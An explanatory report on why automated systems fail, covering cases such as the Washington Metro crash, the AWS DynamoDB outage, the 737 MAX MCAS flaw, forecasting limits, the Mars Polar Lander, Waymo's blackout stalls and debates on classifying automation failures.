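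The failure did not stop trains, but it did produce warnings. The crew that replaced the part saw the section flicker between "occupied" and "vacant", and the maintenance centre opened a work order, but nobody acted on it before the crash. The control system also raised an alarm each time it detected a conflict. Across the network it produced about 8,000 such alarms a week, 3,000 of them for sections that appeared empty with a train inside, and then cleared them automatically. The Metro gave priority to repairs that affected train movements, which favoured sections that stopped trains unnecessarily over sections that failed to detect them.

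The Metro had also had a warning in 2005, when a section of track near Rosslyn station failed to detect stopped trains. The operators of two following trains braked just in time, one stopping about 20 feet short of a collision. Engineers replaced the equipment without finding the cause and introduced a better test, in which technicians laid a wire across the rails in the middle of a section as well as at one end. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after the 2009 crash knew about the new test. The Fort Totten section passed the old test on the day the trouble began because it still detected a wire at one end, but it failed when investigators put the wire in the middle.

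### The Amazon Web Services outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and software to other companies. Late on October 19, 2025, programs could no longer find DynamoDB, the AWS database service in Northern Virginia. Programs find an online service by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), a directory that returns numerical addresses. DynamoDB's addresses change as AWS adds and removes machines, so AWS had automated updates to the directory.

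A program called the Planner wrote plans for the directory. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied them from separate locations, so the updates could continue if one copy failed. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two Enactors interfered with each other.

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, but then took unusually long to apply it.
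2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor, whose check was by now out of date, replaced the new plan for DynamoDB's main address with its old one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up routine deleted the old plan because it was many generations out of date. This removed every address from the directory entry.

The deletion also left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. The fault was a race condition, meaning that the result depended on which operation finished first. It was in the code before that night, but an unusual delay at the wrong moment triggered it. Running three Enactors protected AWS against the loss of one, but it also made the race possible, because a lone Enactor would have had no other Enactor's plan to overwrite.

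Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but other services had problems until the following afternoon. The system that managed AWS's physical servers relied on DynamoDB to check in with each one every few minutes. When the database came back, the system had so many servers to reconnect that attempts expired before it could finish them. Later, new machines went into service before their network settings had arrived. Automatic health checks then failed on working equipment, and other automation removed it from service. Engineers had to switch off part of that automation to restore capacity. Each failure became a fault in the next system, as in Laprie's chain.

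AWS designed its support site to bypass the account-information system if that system gave no successful response. During the outage, the system did respond, but with invalid information, so the site did not bypass it and locked out legitimate customers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The software on flight 124 and in the AWS outage did something its makers had not intended, but the software involved in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes did what its specification required.

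The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. To make it handle like the older models, Boeing added a program called MCAS. When the wings met the oncoming air at too steep an angle, MCAS adjusted the tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If the reading stayed high, MCAS could push the nose down again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected its previous adjustment.

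On October 29, 2018, one of the sensors on a Lion Air MAX read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, MCAS again responded to a false reading from one sensor, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. Indonesian investigators found that MCAS's reliance on one sensor had met certification requirements because Boeing had made incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond.

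The false readings were malfunctions of the sensing equipment. Whether MCAS also malfunctioned depends on whether a bad specification counts as a malfunction.

There are good reasons to say that a system can malfunction while meeting its written specification. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell's *Dependability and its Threats* defines service failure to include cases in which the specification "did not adequately describe" the system's function. Failure is a broader category than malfunction, but the definition shows that meeting a written specification doesn't make a service correct. If only the written specification mattered, a company could also turn a malfunction into correct behaviour by rewriting the specification to match the code.

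A program can also meet its own specification while the larger system violates another. MCAS met its requirements, but the MAX as a whole broke a basic rule of airliner design, that no single fault should bring down the aircraft. An engineer responsible for MCAS could therefore honestly report that it worked, even though the aircraft had a defect.

The main argument against counting flaws in a specification as malfunctions is that almost every failure would then be one. The Waymo car slowed down for a flooded road and drove on, but one could say its specification should have required it to stop. Similarly, an airport's specification could have allowed for fog, and a car's could have allowed for drivers who run red lights. The word "malfunction" would no longer distinguish machines that need repair from machines that need redesign.

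Departures from a specification and mistakes in the specification also need different remedies. Engineers can find a departure by testing the automation against the specification, but software that follows a bad specification will pass. Voting between separately written programs doesn't help either, because three correct versions of MCAS using the same false reading would all have pushed the nose down. To find the mistake, someone had to question the requirement itself, for example by asking what would happen if the sensor was wrong and the pilots were slow to respond. Boeing eventually changed the requirement, and MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree.

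The narrow meaning of malfunction is more useful, as long as investigators record specification errors separately. Otherwise, readers could take "the software did not malfunction" to mean that the software was safe. The MAX also had a software malfunction in the narrow sense. Boeing intended every MAX to alert its pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but because of a mistake in the display software, the alert worked only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional indicator.

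Either a working sensor or a better specification for MCAS would have prevented each crash. But replacing the sensor on the Lion Air jet would not have saved the Ethiopian one, while correcting the specification would have protected every MAX.

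## The unpredictability of the future

Some failures happen because the right action depends on a fact that does not exist yet or that nobody can learn in time. Repairs and better specifications cannot prevent these failures. Suppose software has to predict for an air traffic controller whether two aircraft will be too close in two minutes. If that depends on a turn that one of the pilots has not yet decided to make, the prediction can be wrong even with perfect radar and flawless code.

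A new reading often corrects a noisy one, but here it would only confirm where the aircraft are now. Waiting would show whether the pilot turns, but each second of delay makes a warning less useful.

### Which uncertainty more data can remove

If someone tosses a drawing pin 10,000 times and it lands point up 6,000 times, they know the chance of point up to within about 1 percentage point. More tosses would narrow that margin, but anyone who bets on point up will still lose about 40% of the time. Statisticians use "epistemic" for uncertainty that more data would reduce and "aleatory", from the Latin for a dice player, for uncertainty that would remain.

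The engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen argued in 2009 that the line between aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, depends on the model. A coin toss is random to someone who knows only that the coin is fair. But the statistician Persi Diaconis and colleagues used a machine that tossed a coin the same way each time, so that it always landed the same way up. For someone who can measure the toss precisely enough, much less of the uncertainty is aleatory.

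Calling an event unpredictable is unclear without saying to whom. For automation, the useful question is what anyone could have measured by the time it had to act. A turn already in an aircraft's flight plan is predictable even if the warning software has no access to the plan, and a data link could remove that uncertainty. A data link could not do the same for a turn the pilot has not yet thought of. Some cases fall in between, such as winds that somebody could measure only by sending up thousands of extra balloons. Whether those winds count as unpredictable depends partly on how much anyone is willing to spend.

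### How error grows with the horizon

If an aircraft's speed is uncertain by 5 metres per second, its position is uncertain by 100 metres after 20 seconds and 600 metres after two minutes. Uncertainty about acceleration causes a position error that grows faster, because it equals half the acceleration error times the square of the time. An uncertainty of 0.1 metres per second squared adds only 20 metres after 20 seconds, but 720 metres after two minutes.

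*Conflict Probability Estimation for Free Flight* (Paielli and Erzberger, 1996) examines such errors in air traffic. Aircraft in cruise usually hold a constant airspeed, so the wind changes their ground speed. The error in an aircraft's predicted position along its route typically grew by 0.25 nautical miles a minute, mostly because of errors in the predicted wind. The sideways error stayed at roughly 0.5 to 1 mile because the autopilot corrects it.

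Controllers must keep aircraft at the same altitude at least 5 nautical miles apart, and a conflict is any closer approach, whether or not the aircraft would hit each other. If the software predicts that two aircraft will pass m miles apart, and the error in that prediction follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ, then

P(conflict) = Φ((5 − m)/σ) − Φ((−5 − m)/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For two aircraft that cross at right angles at the same speed and whose errors are independent, σ is √(a² + c²), where a is the error along each aircraft's route and c is the sideways error. The table uses Paielli and Erzberger's growth rate for a and sets c at 1 mile.

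| Minutes before the aircraft meet | σ, in nautical miles | Chance of a conflict if the software predicts a collision | Chance of a conflict if it predicts that they will pass 8 miles apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.1 | 67% | 27% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 94% | 13% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 99.8% | 3% |
| 2 | 1.1 | over 99.9% | 0.4% |

Twenty minutes ahead, a warning about the first pair would be false one time in three, even though the software predicts a direct hit. If the software gave no warning about the second pair, it would miss a conflict about one time in four. Moving the warning threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so warning earlier with the same information means more false alarms, more misses or both. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) likewise describes detection becoming more likely as aircraft get closer to each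 other, and less likely for grazing conflicts than for severe ones.

Paielli and Erzberger point out that a late change of course is more likely to be necessary, but it is harsher and adds more distance to the flight than an early one.

Timing errors can also hide a hazard that stays in one place. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather Hazards* (2026), software predicted that an aircraft would enter an area after about 600 seconds, before a weather hazard there became active, and reported no conflict. The accumulated timing uncertainty was 139 seconds, and an aircraft delayed by that much would have flown into the hazard. Software that allows for the delay warns of the conflict, but it also warns every similar flight that turns out to be on time.

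### How air traffic conflict alerts work

American air traffic controllers get a conflict alert when software projects that two aircraft will soon be too close. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) describes the steps the various algorithms share.

1. Designers choose a minimum safe distance and a look-ahead time.
2. The software projects each aircraft's position from now to the end of the look-ahead time.
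3. It calculates the distance between the aircraft at each projected moment.
4. It gives an alert if any of those distances is at or below the minimum.

The look-ahead time must be long enough for the controller to notice the alert, read the altitudes, choose an instruction and radio it, and for the pilots to respond. TCAS, the cockpit system involved at Überlingen, alerts the pilots directly, so its alerts can come later. Its look-ahead time is typically 30 to 45 seconds, according to *Generative Short-Term Aircraft Trajectory Prediction with Conditional Flow Matching*.

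Allendoerfer and colleagues describe an alert that is based on accurate current data but wrongly predicts a conflict. Two aircraft are heading for the same point from opposite directions, and one will turn 20 degrees left in 12 seconds. The software doesn't have the flight plan, so it projects both aircraft straight ahead and gives an alert. The turn then removes the conflict. Allendoerfer and colleagues call this a "False Alert But Early" because the software could have avoided it by waiting a little longer.

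Two aircraft can be landing safely on parallel runways when one suddenly turns towards the other. The software gives a correct alert almost at once, but the controller has no time to act on it. This is called a "Hit But Late". A longer look-ahead time reduces late hits but increases early false alerts.

It is hard to measure how often either happens, because controllers prevent most conflicts. If a controller responds to an alert by turning one of the aircraft, nobody can tell whether they would have come into conflict. In *Performance Analysis of a Conflict Probe Utilizing Only State Vector Information*, Bilimoria, Paglione and Lee got around this by using almost eight hours of traffic recorded at the Indianapolis control centre in 1999. They shifted the flights in time so that aircraft that had been far apart came too close in the altered recording, with no controller to separate them.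 This produced 546 conflicts.

A program that projected each aircraft's current speed and direction missed many conflicts and gave many false alerts, even less than five minutes ahead. At these short horizons, much of the error came from changes of route or altitude that a flight plan would normally show. Better information could therefore have removed much of the short-range uncertainty, though not all of it, since controllers and pilots don't enter every shortcut in the flight plan. Errors in the tracking data mattered more at longer horizons.

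Some false alerts come from tracking errors rather than from the unpredictability of the future. Allendoerfer and colleagues note that these errors occasionally make the system show an aircraft where there is none, or show one aircraft as two, and the system can then give an alert about an aircraft that doesn't exist. Better tracking can prevent these alerts, but not those that were false only because a pilot later chose to turn.

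### What controllers do with the alerts

Allendoerfer and colleagues examined 607 conflict alerts from 22 American facilities. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts for aircraft between airports and 44% of those for aircraft near airports, and none of these led to a violation of the separation rules. When controllers did act, they usually did so before the alert. The researchers estimated that 81% to 87% of the alerts were a nuisance. That figure includes correct alerts about conflicts that the controller was already resolving, so it is not a rate of false forecasts.

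In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar tracks to classify 497 alerts at five facilities as true or false, and found that 47% were false. They looked for a cry-wolf effect, in which false alerts make controllers ignore true ones or respond late, but found none. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true alerts, or more aircraft coming too close to each other. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

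Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect. The result also contrasts with a laboratory experiment reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006). Students watched a gauge for failures, and those whose automated aid gave many false alarms detected failures less accurately than those with no aid. One likely reason is that the gauge was deliberately hard to read, whereas a controller can look at the radar display and often knows where both aircraft are going. The controller can therefore see why an early false alert sounded, and may not think less of the system for it.

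Frequent false alerts can make a true one harder to interpret. On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the controller's conflict alert sounded about 26 seconds before the collision and was one of five separate alerts in the tower in the last 18 minutes. Controllers there said they often got alerts for aircraft that were not in conflict, such as those on diverging paths.

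The helicopter's crew had told the controller that they could see the airliner and would keep clear of it, though they had probably identified the wrong aircraft. Wilson (2026) notes in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that this arrangement had repeatedly worked before. The straight-line projection was correct this time, but the alert looked the same as it would have if the pilots had been about to turn and avoid the conflict. The controller responded after about six seconds by asking whether the crew had the airliner in sight. He then told them to pass behind it, but a crew member's microphone blocked much of that instruction. NTSB (2026) recommended alerts that show how severe a conflict is.

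TCAS also warned the airliner's crew of traffic about 20 seconds before the collision. It gave no instructions to climb or descend because it does not issue them to a descending aircraft below 900 feet. According to an NTSB presentation (2026), the designers accepted this limit to reduce nuisance alerts.

### Weather and chaos

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout that gave one number as 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The new run soon looked nothing like the old one. The equations contained no randomness, but the tiny difference grew until it dominated the result, a behavior mathematicians call chaos.

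In a chaotic system, errors double at regular intervals instead of growing in proportion to time. Suppose a forecast's error doubles every two days and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 32 times its starting size. The forecast is then useful for ten days. Halving the starting error adds only two days, whereas halving the error in an aircraft's speed doubles how far ahead its position can be predicted.

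Lorenz argued in 1969 that there may be a limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted, however accurate the measurements. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, double faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If halving the measurement error added two days, halving it again added one day, the next halving added half a day, and so on, even perfect instruments could add no more than four days in total. Meteorologists have long put the limit for useful day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks.

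Weather forecasters deal with chaos by running an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. If 40 of 50 runs produce rain, the chance of rain is about 80%, provided the ensemble's past forecasts have matched what happened. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Methodology for Aircraft Conflict Detection Under Wind Uncertainty* (2024) uses ensembles of wind forecasts to predict where aircraft will be.

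AI has improved these forecasts, which shows that part of their earlier error was avoidable. Google DeepMind's GenCast, which Ilan Price and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2025, learned from decades of past weather. In tests on the weather of 2019, which was kept out of its training, its forecasts of up to 15 days ahead beat the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 97% of 1,320 measures. The European Centre put its own AI ensemble into regular service in July 2025 and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures.

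Nobody knows exactly how much further ahead the weather can be forecast. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of the AI model GraphCast and got useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead. But they found the adjustments by working backwards from the weather that followed, so nobody could have made those forecasts at the time. AI models may also be a poor guide to the limit. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that one such model did not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, the process Lorenz thought set the limit.

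### Predicting people's lives

In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in a 2020 paper, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent would lose a job. The teams had almost 13,000 variables on about 4,200 families, collected between the child's birth and age 9.

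The organisers held back some of the answers and scored the predictions by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was 11% smaller than from guessing the average every time. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best machine-learning models.

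When 160 teams fail in much the same way, the data probably lacked the information they needed, though it may have existed elsewhere. Ian Lundberg, Salganik and others later interviewed 40 of the families and published an account of the causes in 2024. Some events that changed a child's course happened after the last data collection, so no survey at age 9 could have included them. Other influences were already present, but the survey had missed them or measured them badly. A better survey would reduce only the second problem. The researchers concluded that people should expect many life outcomes to be hard to predict, even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

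In 2023, Germans Savcisens and colleagues reported a more optimistic result from Denmark. They trained a model on sequences of events from detailed records of millions of people's jobs, income and health, and it predicted early death better than earlier methods did. This is good evidence that more data can help. It doesn't overturn the American result, because death in middle age is a different outcome from a teenager's grades, and signs of poor health often appear years before a death.

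### A good forecast that loses

If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain and it rains, the forecast may still have been right, since it should rain on one in ten such days. A forecast is bad if the evidence available at the time didn't support the probability it gave. A long record of forecasts and outcomes can show whether forecasts were bad, but a single outcome rarely can.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is a common way to score a record of forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

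Imagine a town where it rains on 30% of days, and three forecasters.

| Forecaster | What the forecaster predicts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | A 30% chance of rain every day | 0.21 |
| Ben | 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and it rains that often | 0.09 |
| Cleo | Certain rain on Ben's 90% days and certain dryness on the others | 0.10 |

Ana's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days when she says 30%, but they are useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. Ben's are equally well calibrated and much more informative. On one day in ten, though, the weather goes against his forecast and Ana scores better, so anyone who judged them by one of those days would wrongly prefer Ana. Cleo scores nearly as well as Ben, but a person who believed her would take no precautions on days with a real 10% chance of rain.

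The record has to be fairly long to reveal overconfidence. Suppose an automated system assigns 90% confidence to each forecast but is right only 80% of the time. Over ten independent forecasts, it has a 38% chance of being right at least nine times, and so appearing as accurate as its stated confidence. Over a hundred, its chance of being right at least 90 times is below 1%.

This method works for rain and conflict alerts, which number in the thousands, but it works badly for rare events. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, he found that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers had put it nearer 1 in 100. The previous 24 flights had passed without such a loss, which had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and was almost certain if the managers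 were. Those flights were therefore slight evidence for the managers' figure. Challenger's loss on the 25th flight was a thousand times more likely on the engineers' figure.

Those 24 flights were also a poor guide to the 25th because it launched in colder weather than any of them. To predict an event with no precedent, a forecaster has to choose which past events to count as similar, and that choice can determine the forecast. Feynman noted that about 1 in 25 of all earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, but thought that mature designs built with special care might fail less than 1 time in 100. Before the shuttle flew, no score could settle which group it belonged to. People had to examine the reasons behind each figure, and Feynman found that, by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one.

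## Hard cases and competing classifications

Investigators can look for the cause of a failure by asking what single change would have prevented it. There may be several answers, because a failure can have more than one necessary cause, just as a fire needs both fuel and a spark. A cause is necessary if the failure would not have happened without it. The probable loss of a spacecraft to a false signal, a traffic jam of driverless taxis and a fault in airliner computers each had at least two necessary causes.

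### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on December 3, 1999, and nobody heard from it again. It could not transmit data during its descent, so investigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, had to work out what happened from tests and code. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the engines probably shut down 40 metres above the ground.

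Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of landing or the lander might tip over, so a signal from one leg was enough to shut them down. But the legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the jolt usually caused a brief false signal.

1. It read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. If the false signal lasted long enough, the software stored a touchdown for that leg.
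2. The false signal ended, but the software did not erase the stored touchdown.
3. At 40 metres, the software checked whether any sensor was stuck on. None was, so it marked them all as healthy.
4. It now had a healthy sensor and a stored touchdown, so it shut down the engines.

The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles an hour, instead of the planned 2.4.

If this diagnosis is right, the failure required both the false signal and the software's handling of it. A shorter signal would have done no harm, and a longer one would have been harmless if the software had included one more line to clear the stored value. Engineers added that line to the software for the next lander.

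The false signal was less clearly noise, although *Autonomy in the Real World* (Roy, 2004) calls it a "noise spike". A fresh reading would have corrected it, which is the test for noise. But the jolt produced a false signal in nearly every test, and only the signal's length varied unpredictably. With readings 10 milliseconds apart, a signal shorter than 10 milliseconds never gives two positive readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always does. For a signal between those lengths that starts at a random moment, the probability of two positive readings is (d − 10)/10, where d is its length in milliseconds.

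In two tests on the next lander, the six signals lasted 7.3, 12, 12, 16, 25 and 26.5 milliseconds. Their chances of registering as a touchdown were 0%, 20%, 20%, 60%, 100% and 100%, an average of 50%. If each of three legs independently had a 50% chance, at least one would register a false touchdown 88% of the time. Allowing any leg to stop the engines protected the lander against a sensor that failed to detect the ground, but also made a false touchdown more likely. Requiring two readings gave little protection because they came so close together that the same jolt could cause both.

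Whether the software malfunctioned depends on which specification we judge it by. The requirements for the whole lander prohibited using the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground, but somebody left out this prohibition when transferring the requirements to the software's own specification. The software therefore violated the lander's requirements while apparently meeting its own specification.

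The team could have found the problem in June 1998, when it unfolded the legs with the landing software running, but a wiring error kept the sensors from registering anything. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to check the sensors, but they did not unfold the legs again. An engineer discovered the problem only after the loss, while testing the next lander. The engineer pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines shut down anyway.

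Thomas Young, who chaired a separate investigation for NASA, said the early shutdown was the most probable cause of the loss and called inadequate software design and testing the "underlying cause", according to Spaceflight Now. Singling out the software makes sense as a judgement about where to make repairs, because engineers could have corrected it more easily than they could have stopped the legs from jolting. But the false signal was just as necessary to the crash.

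No flight data confirm any of this. JPL's investigators had "little doubt" about the early shutdown, but they could not rule out six other plausible causes, including rough ground and a heat shield damaged by a tiny meteoroid.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at some junctions, a car asked a remote assistant for confirmation and waited for the answer. The blackout led to so many requests that a backlog formed, and cars stood still in traffic.

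*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Just over 800 Waymo cars drove in the affected area that afternoon and evening, an average of about two long stops per car. Video shown at a hearing showed fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars. Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

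Doubling the rate of requests can turn a brief pause into a long delay. Suppose a company has 800 cars and 20 assistants, who each take half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If each car sends a request after every 30 minutes of driving, the assistants get about 27 a minute and can keep up. If each car sends one after every 15 minutes, they get about 53 a minute and fall behind. The queue grows until 200 cars are stopped, because the 600 still moving then send 40 requests a minute, which the assistants can handle. By then, each car waits about five minutes for an answer.

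Several changes could have prevented the jam. The surge would not have happened if the power had stayed on. The cars would have paused only briefly if there had been enough assistants, and fewer cars would have needed an answer if the software had requested confirmation less often. Waymo chose to change the software, giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively".

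The failure therefore required a change in operating conditions, but it is hard to say that any car was outside its design range. The cars were designed to handle dark signals and crossed thousands of them. The fleet and its staff together had met conditions that Waymo had not prepared them for. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and that they had worked during smaller power cuts.

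The assistants were also erratic partners in this report's sense, since the cars depended on prompt answers and didn't get them, but the label is unfair to people who were answering as fast as they could. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Bad management is not one of the five causes, although it can lead to most of them.

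Quite different causes could have produced a jam that looked much the same from the street. Smith listed several possibilities in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* before Waymo gave its explanation. The blackout might have cut the cars' wireless connections, the cars' software might have rejected the assistants' advice, or Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's account supports an overload but does not rule out bad management of the queue. Smith noticed that some of the taxis were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrived could give a car permission to go while another taxi was still in its way.

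According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo said at a city hearing that the surge had also slowed its answers on the telephone line for emergency workers. Police and firefighters need that line when a driverless car is in their way.

### Airbus computers and solar radiation

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down with its autopilot on. It diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus suspected one of the computers that control pitch and roll, and announced on November 28 that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls needed. About 6,000 A320-family aircraft needed a change before carrying more passengers. Most received an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours, and some older aircraft needed different hardware.

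A fast particle that strikes a memory chip can change a stored 0 to a 1 without damaging the chip. If Airbus's explanation is right, the failure required both the corrupted data and the newer software, since Airbus expected aircraft with the earlier software to fly safely through the same radiation.

Four of the five causes fit this failure to some degree. It was a malfunction because the computer stopped doing what its specification required. It also resembled noise, because no part was broken and a fresh calculation would probably have been correct. Heavy radiation is a change in operating conditions. The failure also involved an unpredictable future, because nobody could have predicted which particle would strike which part of a chip.

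Malfunction is the most useful label, because the aircraft's makers know that particles strike computers at cruising altitude and have to design for them. It also doesn't require settling where the particle came from, since the remedy would be the same. The space-weather researcher Clive Dyer doubted that it came from the Sun, because solar radiation was unremarkable that day, and suggested a cosmic ray from a distant exploding star.

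Airbus could not wait for stronger evidence. If 6,000 aircraft each fly nine hours a day, they fly a total of 54,000 hours a day. At that rate, a failure that happens once in ten million flight hours would occur about twice a year. A single event was enough to reveal the weakness, but Airbus could not realistically have tested aircraft until it happened again.

A Qantas Airbus A330 had pitched down in a similar way in October 2008, injuring more than 100 people. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) explains that the aircraft's electronics had sent some data with the wrong label, so another computer misread them as the angle at which the wings met the air. The false values were so brief that they got past the software's checks. The paper describes this as a basic error combined with a failure in the design of the algorithm.

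### Skraaning and Jamieson's categories

Researchers who study how people work with automation have their own classifications. Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson set off a debate with *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which argues that the usual definitions are too narrow or too broad. If experimenters count only breakdowns of the automation itself as failures, they leave out accidents in which it worked as designed but received false data. If they count every surprise, they can no longer tell what an experiment tested.

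Skraaning and Jamieson reviewed three events in aviation and proposed four categories.

- Elementary failures affect a single component or function. Examples are a programming error, broken hardware and a loss of power.
- Systemic failures come from the way parts work together. A sensor may supply false data to healthy automation, or automation may compensate for a broken part so well that nobody notices it.
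- Breakdowns of human-automation interaction happen when the design doesn't suit the people who use it, for example because the automation has modes they can't see.
- Human or organisational slips include poor training, excessive workload and switching the automation off by accident.

They kept the slips apart from the rest, as problems that automation does not cause. They stressed that their categories describe mechanisms, meaning typical patterns in how a system goes wrong, rather than root causes. A change in the weather and a misleading sensor can therefore both lead to a systemic failure, even though they need different remedies.

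The journal published fifteen commentaries, and Skraaning and Jamieson revised their list in reply. They added loss of hydraulic or pneumatic power to loss of electrical power. They distinguished aircraft with many separate systems, where one bad sensor can set off several alarms, from aircraft with integrated systems, which cope better with a bad sensor but are harder to understand. They reworded some entries that readers might have taken as blaming operators, and accepted that designers' lack of foresight should have been on the list from the start. But they warned that every added detail made the list harder to understand.

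Two of the commentators, Kanaan and Donmez, used the list to survey 164 experiments on driving automation and could place the failures from 93 of them in its categories. In 82 of the 93, the automation entered a hidden or unexpected mode. Only two used a systemic failure. These results contradicted Skraaning and Jamieson's suspicion that experimenters relied almost entirely on sudden, unexplained losses of function, but supported their wider complaint that experiments lack variety.

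### Do the categories overlap?

Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, asked how an elementary failure that produces bad output differs from an interaction breakdown in which unreliable automation misleads its operator. He also asked how hidden faults in the automation's logic, classed as systemic, differ from hidden modes, classed as interaction breakdowns.

Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the effects may be alike, but that an elementary failure involves a loss of function, whereas a breakdown reflects a weakness in the design of the interaction. Designers usually create hidden modes on purpose and faults in logic by accident. This is a real difference, but an investigator may have to find out what the designers intended before choosing a category. Boeing, for instance, deliberately relied on one sensor in the 737 MAX and mistakenly disabled a warning on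 most of the aircraft, but pilots experienced the results together.

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, objected that the list mixes causes with effects. It classes accidentally switching automation off as a human slip, but a badly designed control may have made the slip likely. She preferred a model that shows what can keep a failure from becoming an accident, such as good displays, training and company policies. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that a taxonomy sorts things and need not show how one leads to another. They had also traced most of the slips to conditions such as poor usability and inadequate training.

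That reply is fair to a point, but Endsley had a more serious objection. She saw no evidence that operators respond differently to failures in different categories. If they respond in the same way, trainers gain little by separating the categories. Skraaning and Jamieson accepted that they had no such evidence yet and said they were running experiments on systemic failures with operators in a nuclear plant simulator. Engineers would still need the categories even if operators did not, because a broken sensor and a bad specification need different repairs, though a pilot may respond to both in the same way.

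### Where the system ends

Sometimes every part of a system meets its own standard, but the system as a whole still disappoints people. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024) gives the example of hospital monitors, which can together produce so many alarms that staff stop responding. Calling this an automation failure requires deciding whether the system includes the staff and the hospital's procedures, and who sets the standard it must meet.

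How we classify the blackout, and which organisation should act, also depend on what we count as the system. If the system is one Waymo car, it stopped and waited as its designers intended. If it includes the remote assistants, it was overloaded. If it includes the city's emergency services, plans for removing stalled cars also matter.

Chiou also worries that labels affect who gets blamed. After an accident, "automation failure" leads people to inspect the technology and "human performance" the operator, but neither draws attention to a company or regulator that knew about the problem. She suggests overlapping labels instead of separate columns. Poor training, for example, could count as both an organisational slip and an interaction breakdown, because a clearer design might have needed less training. Another benefit is that the people responsible for each part would have to meet and solve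 the problem together.

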